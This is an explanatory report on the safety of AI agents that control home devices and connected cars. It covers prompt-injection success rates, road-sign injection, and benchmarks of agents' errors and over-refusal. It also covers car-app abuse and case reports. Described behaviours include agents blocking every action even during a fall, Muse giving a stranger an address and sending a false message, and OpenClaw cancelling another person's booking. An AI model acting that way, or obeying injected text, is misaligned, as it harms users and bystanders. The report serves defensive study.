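Researchers have also attacked assistants through the microphone, starting before assistants had language models. In 2017 a team at Zhejiang University in China gave voice assistants commands in ultrasound, which people can't hear. Two years later, researchers in Japan and the United States sent commands by pointing a laser at the microphone. Both attacks used ordinary commands delivered in an unusual way. Nassi and colleagues cite later work in which researchers hid instructions for language models in images and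 sound recordings.

A similar problem can arise without an attacker, because homes are full of speech and text that resemble commands. An actor on television may tell someone to turn off the lights. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with a camera and a microphone could tell such speech and text from real requests.

The researchers wrote and acted out 19 scenarios in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. In seven, someone spoke, but not to the agent. Three involved speech from a television or text on a screen. Four concerned health alerts, including a real fall and a yoga pose that resembled one. One involved several people in the room with conflicting wishes, and two contained genuine commands. The last two were still pictures, which tested only whether the system could tell an empty room from an occupied one.

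For each of the 17 video clips, the system had to carry out a proposed action, block it or ask the user. Acting was correct in only three clips, those with the two commands and the real fall. A program that never acts is right in 14 of the 17 clips, or 82%, even though it ignores both commands and leaves the injured person on the floor. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted wrong actions and completed requests separately.

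| System | Acted when it should not have (of 14) | Acted when it should have (of 3) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that never acts | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| Simple detectors (estimated) | 14 | 3 | 18% |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 76% |
| Vision model with speech transcripts | 4 | 0 | 59% |
| Audio-visual model with transcripts | 0 | 0 | 6% |
| Three specialist agents | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| Two models and a judge | 1 | 1 | 65% |

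The simple detectors look for a wake word, a body position or a phrase on a screen. The researchers worked out what such detectors would do instead of running them. Every clip contained something that would trigger one, so the score of 14 wrong actions is largely due to the test's design. A real detector would miss some of these cues.

Most of the language-model set-ups had the opposite problem and refused nearly everything. The three specialist agents blocked all 17 actions, as the program that never acts would have done. When it had transcripts of the speech, the audio-visual model asked the user every time. This may not have been caution, because in another set-up the same model changed its decision on 16 of the 17 clips when the researchers repeated the test. Giving the vision model transcripts made it less safe, which the researchers attribute to errors in the transcripts.

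No set-up that used a language model responded to the real fall. An agent that avoids harm by refusing to act is therefore not safe for every job, since ignoring a fall could be fatal, while ignoring a request to dim the lights is only a nuisance. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a physical sensor to detect possible falls and the model to filter out false alarms. A system that always picked the better of the simple detectors and the vision model would be right in 16 of 17 clips, but nobody has built one.

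This pilot was small, with only three clips that called for action, so each of them moves the completion rate by 33 percentage points. The models were also fairly small, at 30 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the larger ones in commercial assistants may do much better. The problem with the 82% figure doesn't depend on model size, though. If a manufacturer advertises that its assistant makes the right decision 95% of the time, a buyer still needs to know how many of those decisions were to do nothing.

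### How often an injected message succeeds

The studies of Gemini give no success rates, and the home pilot is too small to provide reliable ones. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often prompt injection succeeded against the personal agent OpenClaw. The tests used simulated offices with no household devices, but they are still relevant to homes because the same agent can control lights or locks once its owner connects them.

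The researchers wrote 120 cases, eight for each combination of five kinds of work and three attack channels. The channels were a skill file (instructions that the agent treats as part of its normal procedures), an email from a sender the agent had reason to trust, and a web page. Each case was a conversation of up to 64 messages, and the agent encountered the hostile text about three-quarters of the way through. The user then made ordinary requests, such as for summaries and draft emails, which gave the agent chances to leak data or pass on false details. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the whole harmful action.

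Wei and colleagues tested five models with the OpenClaw agent framework, and also tested one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with two other frameworks. They ran each of the 120 cases three times on each of these seven combinations, for a total of 2,520 runs, and took the majority result. Their software intercepted every action that would have affected the outside world.

| Model and framework | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
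|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenClaw | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3, OpenClaw | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |

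With OpenClaw, all five models were most vulnerable to skill files and least vulnerable to web pages. Someone who installs a stranger's skill to control their lights is therefore likely to face more risk from that file than from anything the agent reads online. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's version of OpenClaw, runs the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. The sandbox did not lower the attacks' overall success rate, perhaps because many of them misused access that the agent needed for its work.

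The kind of action also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded a password or other credential and never carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases. It is unclear whether either model would unlock a front door under such an attack. A model that refuses to delete files might not treat `lock.unlock` as destructive, because it is a routine command.

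Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also better at spotting orders than false statements. In three closely matched cases, it challenged two web pages that contained orders to change a record, but accepted a third that contained only a false claim that something was wrong, and repeated the claim in a report. Three cases are too few for a firm conclusion. But a household agent might similarly turn up the heating because of a false frost warning, and a filter that looks for commands would miss the warning because it contains none.

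In a sample of eight finance cases, the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 50% in conversations of 10 messages to 77.5% in conversations of 64. Always-on agents tend to accumulate long histories, so starting a new conversation before an important request may help, although none of these studies tested this with household devices.

These percentages apply only after a hostile text has reached the agent, and the researchers refined their texts over many attempts. The rates are therefore not the chance that an email from a stranger will hijack an agent. All five models have newer successors, which may resist such attacks better. But Wei and colleagues cite a confirmed case of prompt injection outside the laboratory, which the security company Palo Alto Networks described in a March 2026 report.

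Still, the rates help with part of the earlier calculation, which supposed that one household in a thousand suffers a hijacking each year. If hostile emails about locks succeeded 45% of the time, as the office emails did against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with OpenClaw, attackers would reach that rate by sending about one well-made email a year for every 450 households. None of these experiments could measure how many such emails attackers send.

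## Laboratory tests of agents' mistakes with household devices

An agent can also operate the wrong device even when nobody has tampered with what it reads. The worked example with the lock and the lamps used an assumed rate of one such mistake per thousand commands. Agents in simulated homes fail far more often than that, although many of those failures would be harmless.

### Requests for things that aren't there

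For *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) built 100 simulated homes with at least 47 devices each and used GPT-3.5 to write more than 170,000 instructions for them. Some instructions were valid, and others were impossible to carry out, such as changing the mode of an air purifier in a storeroom without one. The researchers included the impossible ones because people misspeak or give instructions when drunk.

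Each model received a list of the devices, their current settings and their functions, followed by a request. It had to answer a valid request with the exact commands and an impossible one with an error code. A request counted as a success only if the model got every operation in it right. Of the 13 models Li and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3-mini did best overall when also given four solved examples.

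| Request | o3-mini with examples | GPT-4o with examples | GPT-4o without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | 84% | 74% | 47% |
| Impossible, one device | 88% | 87% | 79% |
| Valid, several devices | 58% | 46% | 14% |
| Impossible, several devices | 64% | 62% | 0% |
| Mixed, with valid and impossible parts | 38% | 23% | 2% |

Mixed requests involved about six devices on average, so a model had about six chances to fail.

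An agent's mistake can be dangerous when it sends a command to the wrong device. If someone asks for the garage light in a garage that has no smart light, for example, the agent might open the garage door instead, and the hub would accept the command. Li and colleagues warn that mistakes of this kind could start a kitchen appliance or unlock a door. A command to a device that doesn't exist, such as an air purifier the home doesn't have, is harmless because a real hub will reject it.

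Many of the failures were less worrying. About a third of GPT-4o's errors involved the wrong format, such as stray quotation marks, which a hub would probably reject. In other cases it wrongly treated a valid request as impossible, such as when it refused to set a bedroom light to 50% because the light was off. The 0% in the table may also be partly due to format. The scoring appears to require a separate error code for each impossible part of a request, so a model that gave one code for the whole request would fail even though it hadn't operated any device.

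### How a score of 90% can hide six failures in ten

Many researchers report an F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers. It combines precision (the share of the agent's commands that were correct) with recall (the share of the required commands that the agent sent):

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Take ten requests that each need six commands. The agent handles four of them perfectly. In each of the other six, it gets five commands right and sends one wrong command in place of the sixth. Precision and recall for those six requests are both 5/6, so their F1 is 83.3%. The average over all ten is:

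**(4 × 100% + 6 × 83.3%) ÷ 10 = 90%**

Yet the agent did exactly what the user asked only 40% of the time. The gap was almost as wide in HomeBench, where o3-mini had an F1 of about 86% but a success rate of 38% on mixed requests.

F1 also scores a missing command the same as an extra one. It is 89% if the agent sends only four of the five commands a request needs, and also 89% if the agent sends all four commands a request needs but unlocks the back door as well. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) reports separate rates for extra and missing commands, which would be much more useful to a householder.

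### The Oregon State study

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used F1 in their October 2026 study. They drew 250 mixed requests from HomeBench and gave them to six models in four ways. In two of these, the model answered in a single attempt, using either unmodified prompts or prompts that software had improved with HomeBench examples. The other two, ReAct and Reflexion, ran the model in a loop. In ReAct, the model reasons, acts and looks at the result before its next step. Reflexion adds a check on progress and written notes about what went wrong.

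| Model | Unmodified | Improved prompt | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 87% | 89% | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86% | 86% | 85% | 85% |
| Grok | 86% | 90% | 88% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 85% | 78% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46% | 52% | 45% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34% | 38% | 28% | 29% |

Every model except Grok scored lower when run as an agent, though most of the drops were smaller than the margin of error of about 6 points. The choice of model affected the score much more. The study doesn't report how many requests each model completed perfectly, so Grok could have scored 90% while completing fewer than half of them perfectly.

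The two engineers also wrote a test of recovery from failures, such as power cuts, cloud outages, sensors that disagree and threats to life. They generated the cases with Claude Opus 4.7 and checked each by hand. On the 25 cases for which they report results, F1 ranged from 33.2% to 48.6%. Averaged over the six models, F1 was 43.5% with ReAct, 42.3% with Reflexion and 43.4% with no modification, and most of the individual scores have a margin of 8 to 10 points either way. These results hardly support the engineers' conclusion that looping agents did better than unmodified models here, or their recommendation of agents for this job. The engineers report no separate score for threats to life, and 25 cases spread over ten categories would leave only two or three for it.

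Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez then connected their agents to a working Home Assistant hub with some real devices, including a light, and some dummy ones. They left out critical devices. The agent used a temporary, revocable access token and had no tools for the operating system or the network settings. It switched lights on and off, reported the weather and wrote automations that worked.

When the engineers asked for information from the restricted part of the system, the agent lacked permission but tried to get the information with the tools it did have, and failed. The engineers don't report how often this happened. Such persistence is useful when an agent is looking for a lost setting, but it could be a problem if one of the permitted tools offered a way around the restriction. The restriction held because the software enforced it, and the agent's own judgement played no visible part.

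### Results with models from 2026

The most useful recent test is *SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities. It has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes, the largest with 31 rooms and 135 devices. For tasks that change something in the house, the simulator compares the final state of the devices with the intended one. An agent fails if it changes any device unrelated to the request, so it gets no credit for turning on the right lamp if it also opens the blinds.

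The researchers tested 13 models, including three strong ones from early 2026. These are their success rates when they could look up the state of the home before acting:

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, explicit commands | 94.0% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Several devices or conditions | 84.4% | 81.2% | 78.0% |
| Vague requests | 92.0% | 91.3% | 84.7% |
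| Automations | 64.0% | 68.7% | 49.3% |
| Remembered preferences | 86.0% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| All tasks, including two types not shown | 85.2% | 84.1% | 79.6% |

These models are clearly better than those in HomeBench, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Models handled vague requests better when they could check the home before acting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled only 61.3% of these requests when it had to respond in one step from a summary of the home. Large homes were also harder. In the same one-step set-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 95.3% in the simplest homes to 83.8% in the most complex.

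No model got more than 70.7% of the automations right in either set-up, and a faulty rule can cause the same error every night. An owner who lets an agent draft a rule for the heating or the front door therefore needs to check when it will run as well as what it will do. *SimuHome* (2025) similarly found that models could follow explicit commands but struggled to make two devices finish at the same time.

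### When the instruction itself is dangerous

An agent can also cause harm by doing exactly what it was told. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gave simulated household robots 450 hazardous tasks, such as putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on. The robots used nine agent designs, all without added safety instructions.

In 300 of the tasks, the instruction named the exact objects and actions. With GPT-4 as the model, the most cautious of the nine designs refused 10% of these tasks, and six refused none. Based on the final state of the simulated objects, the designs completed between 16% and 60% of the tasks. When GPT-4 judged the written plans instead, the highest completion rate was 69%.

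The robots that did little damage did so mostly because they were incompetent. Yin and colleagues compared the results with those on 300 harmless tasks of similar length and estimated that poor planning prevented more of the dangerous outcomes than refusal or deliberate failure did. A more capable model would lose this accidental protection and would have to be more cautious to do as little damage.

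Another 50 tasks resembled ordinary cooking accidents. In one, the robot had to use a stove burner, turn it off within two steps and then water a plant. The best design completed 70% of these tasks safely and 11% unsafely, and didn't finish the rest. The researchers also had GPT-4 inspect each planned step and stop anything unsafe. This blocked some of the hazardous tasks but also many harmless ones, and it barely helped with the longer tasks.

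Yin and colleagues found that changing the model made little difference to safety. *SafeMind* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It reran the test with GPT-4o, and one of the designs that had never refused with GPT-4 refused 37% of the detailed hazardous tasks. Another refused only 12.7% and completed 50.7%.

Current models can still cause harm when they control a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compared how often seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, refused harmful tasks in text, in simulation and, for six of them, on a real two-armed robot. It concludes that "LLM refusal does not survive robot control". A survey, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra caused the harmful outcome in all five tasks that Sun and Zhang tried on a physical arm. They ran each task only once, so the result shows that the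 failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens.

All these tests involve robots that handle objects, whereas a household agent usually sends commands to a hub. Still, an owner shouldn't assume that an assistant that warns people about fire hazards in conversation will refuse to turn on an oven.

The instruction may also sound harmless, such as "Preheat the oven", which is dangerous only if someone has left a plastic tray inside. An agent has to notice that from the information it has. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise trouble from device data, such as a door left unlocked while everyone is out or a tap that has run for too long. Half of the 4,400 samples were normal.

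On snapshots of a home at one moment, GPT-5 caught 69% of the problems and raised false alarms on 5.5% of the normal samples. Gemini 3 Pro caught 85% but raised false alarms on about 30%. On sequences of events, which were much harder, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 score, 67.6%, but raised false alarms on 78% of the normal samples. A program that always raised the alarm would have scored 66.7%, because half of the samples contained a problem. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a program that never acted did well.

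### From test scores to a household's error rate

The best models in SMH-Bench failed on about 6% of single, explicit commands. That is 60 times the rate in the worked example, but an owner can't substitute one for the other, because the example uses the rate of errors that operate a lock wrongly, while a failure in these tests may be a command that the agent never sent. The mix of requests is also artificial. Impossible and mixed requests make up more than 60% of HomeBench's test set, and few households ask that often for a device they don't have, such as an air purifier.

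Other features of the tests could lead them to understate the true error rate. HomeBench uses only written English and ignores differences between brands, so it leaves out misheard speech and devices that behave in unexpected ways. A 2026 review, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, notes that safety tests of agents in physical settings still mostly use household simulators. The Oregon State engineers used a real hub but report no error rate from it.

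On the other hand, the percentages for household devices probably all overstate how often the strongest models of October 2026 make mistakes with ordinary commands. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez deliberately chose cheap models, and most of the SafeAgentBench results come from GPT-4, an older model. It is less clear that the strongest models are more careful. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), agents often broke safety requirements while completing their tasks, and models with higher success rates weren't correspondingly safer.

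The success and F1 scores also give every failure the same weight, whether the agent left a lamp off or a door open. *CAPSafe* (2026) grades hazards by severity, but it is about household robots. To decide whether to let an agent control a lock, an owner would need to know how often it unlocks a door without being asked. A success rate averaged over lamps, blinds and air conditioners can't show that.

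## Connected cars: security research, court evidence and driving experiments

Cars have a longer record of remote attacks than household agents. Security researchers have taken control of cars over the internet since at least 2015, and courts in Australia and the United States have dealt with people accused of using car apps to harass a partner. None of these cases involved an AI agent, but an agent would normally reach a car through the same accounts and send the same commands.

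People often confuse three separate systems in a modern car:

- The remote-control account works through the maker's app. It can lock the doors, start the heating or show where the car is, and an outside agent can use it if the owner connects the two.
- The cabin assistant answers spoken requests from people in the car. An outside agent usually has no direct connection to it.
- The driving software steers, brakes and accelerates. None of the commands that Tesla publishes for outside programs operates it, although a program can send the car a destination.

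### What Tesla accepts from an outside program

Tesla's *Vehicle Commands* shows what an agent could do with one of the company's cars. It lists commands that unlock the doors, open the trunk, start the car, set the temperature and stop charging. Others turn on a speed limit, parental controls or valet mode, which restricts what a parking attendant can do with the car. The horn, headlight and window commands work only when the car is parked.

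One command operates HomeLink, a transmitter in some cars that opens garage doors. An owner might keep her garage door off the list of devices that her hub exposes to an agent, but if she then links her car, the agent can control the door whenever the car is within range.

To unlock a Tesla, a program goes through five steps:

1. The owner signs in and approves a list of scopes, and the program receives an access token, as Tesla's *Third-Party Tokens* explains.
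2. The owner uses the Tesla app to add the program's virtual key to the car. This key is a pair of codes. The program's side keeps one secret, and the car stores the other.
3. Software signs the "unlock" command with the secret code.
4. Tesla's servers check the token and forward the command.
5. The car checks the signature against its stored keys and unlocks the doors.

The last two checks are separate, according to *vehicle command*, a copy on pkg.go.dev of the instructions for Tesla's software. A thief who stole only the token could not unlock most Teslas, because that also requires the secret code. Model S and X cars from before 2021 and most business vehicles are exceptions.

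The signature shows which program sent the command, but not whether the owner wanted it.

Some companies also make the set-up much easier. Tessie lets a program use a single key in place of Tesla's sign-in process and signs commands automatically. Teslemetry's *Command signing* describes a similar service. Anyone who copies an agent's key for such a service may be able to send the same commands. PyPI, a directory of Python software, lists a tool called tescmd that connects Teslas to OpenClaw and to apps that use the Model Context Protocol. A personal agent can therefore already send commands to a Tesla's locks, although the listing doesn't show how many people have set this up.

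### One permission for the heating and the locks

An owner can limit a program through its scopes, but some of Tesla's scopes are broad. These four, from Tesla's *Authentication*, matter most for an agent:

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `vehicle_device_data` | Reading live data, service history and ownership details |
| `vehicle_location` | Reading the car's precise or approximate location |
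| `vehicle_charging_cmds` | Starting, stopping and scheduling charging, and reading where the car has charged |
| `vehicle_cmds` | Unlocking, remote starting, viewing the live camera, adding or removing drivers, scheduling software updates |

An agent that charges the car when electricity is cheap needs only the charging scope. It could learn where the car usually charges, which is often the owner's home, but it could not open the doors.

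Heating has no scope of its own, so an owner who wants the agent to warm the car on winter mornings apparently has to approve `vehicle_cmds`, which also covers unlocking the car and adding a driver. Adding a driver may be more serious than unlocking the car, because that person could keep access after the owner has relocked the doors and disconnected the agent. Another scope, `offline_access`, lets a program renew its token without another login, so it can still have access after the owner has forgotten granting it.

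According to Tesla's *Announcements and Changelog*, the company narrowed some access in November 2024 by making location a separate permission, and since May 2025 owners have been able to see in the app how outside programs use their cars.

It is unclear what most other makers accept from outside programs, but their own apps offer similar controls, and some agents can operate those apps. Katharine Kemp and Emma Buxton-Namisnyk of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) examined 15 brands sold in Australia for *No Safe Distance*, a report on domestic abuse published in November 2026. Australasian Lawyer's *Connected cars pose domestic and family violence risks, UNSW report warns* (2026) reported that 87% of the brands offered remote unlocking or access and 80% offered remote climate control. Media Drum World's *How smart-car apps are being used for coercive control* (2026) reported that all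 15 advertised location tracking and 67% advertised digital keys that let a phone unlock and start the car.

### Assistants in the cabin

Several carmakers have put language models in their cars. When Volkswagen added ChatGPT to its voice assistant in 2024, it promised that ChatGPT would have no access to vehicle data. Tesla installed xAI's Grok in July 2025. Grok could not send commands to the car at first, but in December Tesla let it set and change destinations. These limits may have changed since, and as of late 2026 it is unclear how much of the car each assistant can operate.

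A cabin assistant can receive text from strangers even without a link to an outside agent. Tesla's commands include one for calendar entries stored in the car. If an assistant read those entries aloud and could also operate the windows, it might be vulnerable to the kind of calendar invitation that Nassi and colleagues used against Gemini. This is an inference from the design, and it is unclear whether any assistant now on sale has both abilities.

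### From the Jeep to the customer account

In the best-known attack on a car, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of an unmodified Jeep Cherokee in July 2015. They entered through a flaw in its infotainment system, the computer behind the central screen, and reached the steering and brakes. The maker recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, according to Centrum.cz's *Hackeři už nepotřebují ani vstát z gauče, aby vám ukradli auto*.

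Some later attacks did not require access to the car's own computers. In 2024, Sam Curry and three other researchers found that they could register as a dealer on a Kia website and use dealer access to make themselves the account holder for a stranger's car. Given its number plate, they needed about 30 seconds to gain the ability to locate, unlock and start it. Kia fixed the flaw before they published their findings that September.

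Curry and Shubham Shah then found a similar weakness at Subaru, which they disclosed in January 2025. They reset an employee's password on an internal website without proving who they were, and got past the second login check. The employee's account let them find a customer by surname and postcode, unlock or start the car, and read a year of its past locations. Subaru fixed the weakness within a day of their report.

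In both cases, the researchers gained the powers of a legitimate account, and the maker's systems passed on their commands as usual. An owner who had refused to connect an agent would have been just as exposed.

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology catalogued 413 software flaws in connected vehicles, documented between January 2022 and September 2024. Centrum.cz reports that 36.2% (about 150) were in mobile apps, web portals and cloud services outside the car. Another 14.8% were in the equipment that connects the car to the network. These figures count known flaws, not attacks, and researchers can examine a website more easily than a brake controller, so the true distribution may differ. Still, they suggest that securing the online account matters at least as much as securing the car itself.

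A newer experiment shows that the car itself can still be attacked. Dan Hreszczuk of the security company Fortify Labs spent two weeks with a BYD Shark 6 pickup truck for the Australian television programme *Four Corners*. NTV's *Bağlantılı araçlar ne kadar güvenli?* (2026) reported that he then tracked the truck, listened through its microphone, locked its doors and turned off its headlights from a distance while someone was driving at night. One of the access points he used had no password.

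Hreszczuk also used the truck to attack a voice assistant. He recorded a journalist saying "Hey Siri" in the cabin and added his own questions to the recording. When the journalist left an unlocked iPhone behind, Hreszczuk played the result through the truck's speakers, and Siri read out the journalist's home address and date of birth. An agent on the same phone might have accepted a more harmful request, but he didn't test that.

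The two weeks of physical access limit what this experiment proves. Hreszczuk withheld some technical details to prevent copying, so it is unclear how much of that time an attacker would need or whether the method works on other Shark 6 trucks.

Owners may also wait a long time for security fixes. In 2025, researchers disclosed flaws in Bluetooth software that gave them access to the infotainment systems of Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Škoda models. The supplier had released a fix in September 2024, but some cars may still have lacked it almost a year later, according to Business Motoring's *Software-defined vehicles risk cyberattack, safety systems cannot be fixed remotely*. That account comes from the eSync Alliance, an industry group with an interest in promoting remote updates.

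### The Sydney case

Someone with valid access to a connected car can use it to do harm without hacking it. In September 2026, a court in western Sydney convicted businessman Enrico Pucci of 30 domestic violence offences against his former partner, whom the press calls Stacey. The offences included using the Tesla app to harass her.

Stacey had bought the car while they were a couple. When she had trouble with its technology, Pucci offered to help and told her that this required registering the car in his name, according to police documents quoted in Jalopnik's *I Am In Your Car. I Am In Your Maps*. She agreed, and he still controlled the account after she left him in October 2025.

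The following month, the car's alarm woke her three times in one night. In the morning, she found a parental-control profile she could not open. Tech Times UK's *Woman's Abusive Ex Remotely Controlled Her Tesla's Speed, Temperature and Locks* (2026) reported from the court files that Pucci repeatedly switched the cabin between extreme heat and cold between 6 and 12 November. He also turned on valet mode, which according to the police cut the car's speed to 40 km/h and put her at risk. He tried seven times to disconnect the car from its charger, according to Digi24's *Ai crezut că vei scăpa basma curată. Sunt în mașina ta*.

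Accounts differ on whether Pucci changed the car's locking remotely. Telecinco's *Condenado por controlar el Tesla de su exmujer a distancia para acosarla* (2026) reports that he did. elDiarioAR's *Cómo el Tesla de una mujer fue controlado a distancia*, a longer account of the documents, establishes only that he could have. He could also set a curfew. According to the owner's manual that Jalopnik cites, this feature sends an alert when someone drives between 11 pm and 4 am, so he would have learned that Stacey was out, but the feature would not have stopped the car.

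Judge Peter Feather sentenced Pucci to two years and three months in prison, with no parole for 15 months. He treated the app as one of several ways Pucci had dominated Stacey over four years, and found that the conduct as a whole was coercive and controlling. The sentence also covers assault and strangulation, so it does not show what sentence misuse of the app alone would bring. Because Pucci pleaded guilty, the court had little reason to test the technical details in the police documents. Telecinco reported that Pucci planned to appeal the sentence.

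Tesla's tokens and signatures did not protect Stacey, because the system recognised Pucci as an authorised user. An agent linked to an owner's account could have many of the same powers, depending on its scopes. Someone who hijacked the agent might be able to turn on valet mode while the owner was on a motorway. The case also suggests that commands other than steering and braking can be dangerous on the road.

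A carmaker may be slow to intervene in a dispute over access. A woman in San Francisco told police that her husband was stalking her through their Tesla despite a restraining order. In her lawsuit, described in The Star's *An abused wife took on Tesla over tracking tech. She lost* (2023), she said she had been asking Tesla to disable his account since 2018. The judge sided with Tesla in 2022. He wrote that both spouses "had a right" to use the technology and that it was unclear how Tesla could check her allegations (CleanTechnica, 2023).

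In an earlier case in Tasmania, a man had helped his partner buy a Land Rover, which gave him access to its keys and identification number. According to WhichCar, those were enough to pass the app's security checks, which let him track the car and start or stop it remotely. When people share a car, who sets up the account therefore matters as much as how strong the password is.

### Road signs as instructions

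An outsider may also be able to influence driving software without an account, by putting words where a camera will see them. In 2025, a team led by researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz tested this on vision-language models, which process both images and text. They added signs with short written orders to pictures of traffic and gave the pictures to DriveLM, a research system that chooses a car's next action. DriveLM made the decision the researchers wanted in about 82% of trials. In tests with printed signs and a small remote-controlled car, the attack worked in more than 80% of trials when GPT-4o made the decisions.

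These attacks use road signs for prompt injection. The researchers used software to search for the most effective wording and appearance, so an improvised sign would probably do worse. They didn't attack any production car. The DriveLM tests used pictures, and the model car lacked the additional sensors and safety checks that a road car may have.

The result could still matter for cars on sale. The Chinese carmakers Li Auto and XPeng use models that combine vision and language in their driving software. It is unclear whether anyone has tested those cars with such signs.

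Production cars without a language model have already misread altered signs. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read it as 85, and the car began to speed up under cruise control. A language model could widen the problem, because it might follow a written order as well as misread a number. Restricting a household agent would not help with either attack, so the driver would have to notice the mistake and take over.

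### What an owner can do, and what it costs

Owners have several ways to limit remote access, and most cost little:

| Option | What it prevents | Cost or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse links to outside programs | An agent using the maker's interface | No automatic charging or heating through the agent |
| Approve charging only | Unlocking and remote starting by the agent | The agent can see where the car charges |
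| Revoke a program's access | Further commands from that program | The owner has to remember that the link exists |
| Require a PIN to drive | Driving away without the PIN | A code before each trip, and the doors can still open |
| Remove former users | Commands from an ex-partner or previous owner | The owner may lack the authority to remove them |
| Disable remote services | Most commands through the app | Possible loss of crash alerts and theft tracking |

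Refusing to link the car to an agent is the simplest choice for someone who rarely needs remote control, since the maker's app still works. An agent that reads the owner's email might still get access by resetting the car account's password, as it might with a smart lock's. An owner can reduce that risk by using a separate email address for the car that the agent can't read.

A Tesla owner can revoke a program's access by deleting its virtual key on the car's Locks screen, which stops its commands immediately. Tesla's *Virtual Keys for Third-Party Applications* explains that she can also do this from her account's security page when she is away from the car. If she used a service such as Tessie, removing the agent alone may leave the service's key in place, so she should revoke the service's access.

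A PIN would help if a hijacked agent unlocked the car and started it for a thief. But Tesla publishes a command that turns off the PIN requirement remotely on cars with firmware from late 2023 onward. Only owners and fleet managers can use it, but a program that an owner has authorised may well count as the owner. If Tesla lets an added driver link programs, connecting the agent through a driver's account should prevent it from using this command.

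Removing former users is urgent after a separation or a sale, but it can be difficult. *From smart cars to tracking devices*, a page by the Australian regulator eSafety, warns that people have to reset access in several places and can easily miss one. The owner should check the app's list of drivers, the digital keys and the phones paired with the car. Someone leaving an abusive partner may want to talk to a specialist support service first, because the partner may notice the loss of access and react violently.

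None of this works if the other person legally controls the account, as Pucci did. In Tech Times UK's *Woman Says Ex Used BMW's App to Stalk Her* (2026), a woman whose ex-husband allegedly tracked her through the app says a dealership told her to buy another car. In *Design failures make smart cars a new weapon for violent partners*, the regulator eSafety asks manufacturers to provide emergency lockouts and safe account transfers. Kemp goes further and argues that manufacturers shouldn't offer a function when its risks are great and its benefits trivial.

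Disabling remote services has the biggest drawbacks, because in some cars the same connection carries automatic crash calls, stolen-vehicle tracking and software updates, including security fixes. New car models in the European Union have had to include an emergency call system since 2018. It works without a subscription, so cancelling the app should not affect it, but unplugging the car's modem might. The UNSW researchers also found that drivers may have no way to turn some features off, even after discovering that someone is misusing them. Buyers can ask the dealer beforehand which remote functions the owner can disable and whether crash calls would still work afterwards.

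## Case reports and field observations of personal agents

The man convicted in Sydney sent the commands to his ex-partner's Tesla himself. In several other recent cases, an AI agent did something its user had not asked for or expected. None of these cases involved an injury or a break-in, and it is unclear whether any household agent had caused either by November 2026. These agents were handling sales, bookings and email, but some of the same products can also control a house.

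### A stranger at the door

Matt Robb was selling a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had agreed to a sale. Robb's "always allow" setting let it give his address to a stranger. When the buyer arrived, Muse messaged him from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!", although Robb wasn't there and knew nothing about the visit, KSL reported.

The buyer had a wasted trip, and a stranger learned where Robb lived. The two later made amends, but Robb pointed out that the visit could have gone much worse at the home of someone more vulnerable. Muse could have asked for approval before it accepted an offer or gave out an address. Robb could also have left the address out of his reply template, a precaution that would have worked whatever the agent did. A false message like this one would matter in a home too, because an owner who is away may rely on the agent to tell her whether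 a door is locked.

Meta disputes a second complaint about Muse. Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. Magazine, reported that Muse had monitored the notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without his permission. Meta replied that a user has to turn on both an Apple security setting and a Messages connector before Muse can do this. Aten said he had not granted those permissions. If he is right, an owner who has kept an agent out of her text messages may still be letting it see the login codes for her lock or car in notifications. In October, Apple announced new controls on agents' access to mail, messages and browsing history.

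### A lost place on a waiting list

In the Australian gym case, a man whom ABC News called Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, let OpenClaw book his classes. He was fourth on the waiting list for one class and wanted to move up. The agent found that the booking system let any customer cancel anyone else's reservation. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the first person on the list, which moved Andrew up to third, and it could not reverse the cancellation.

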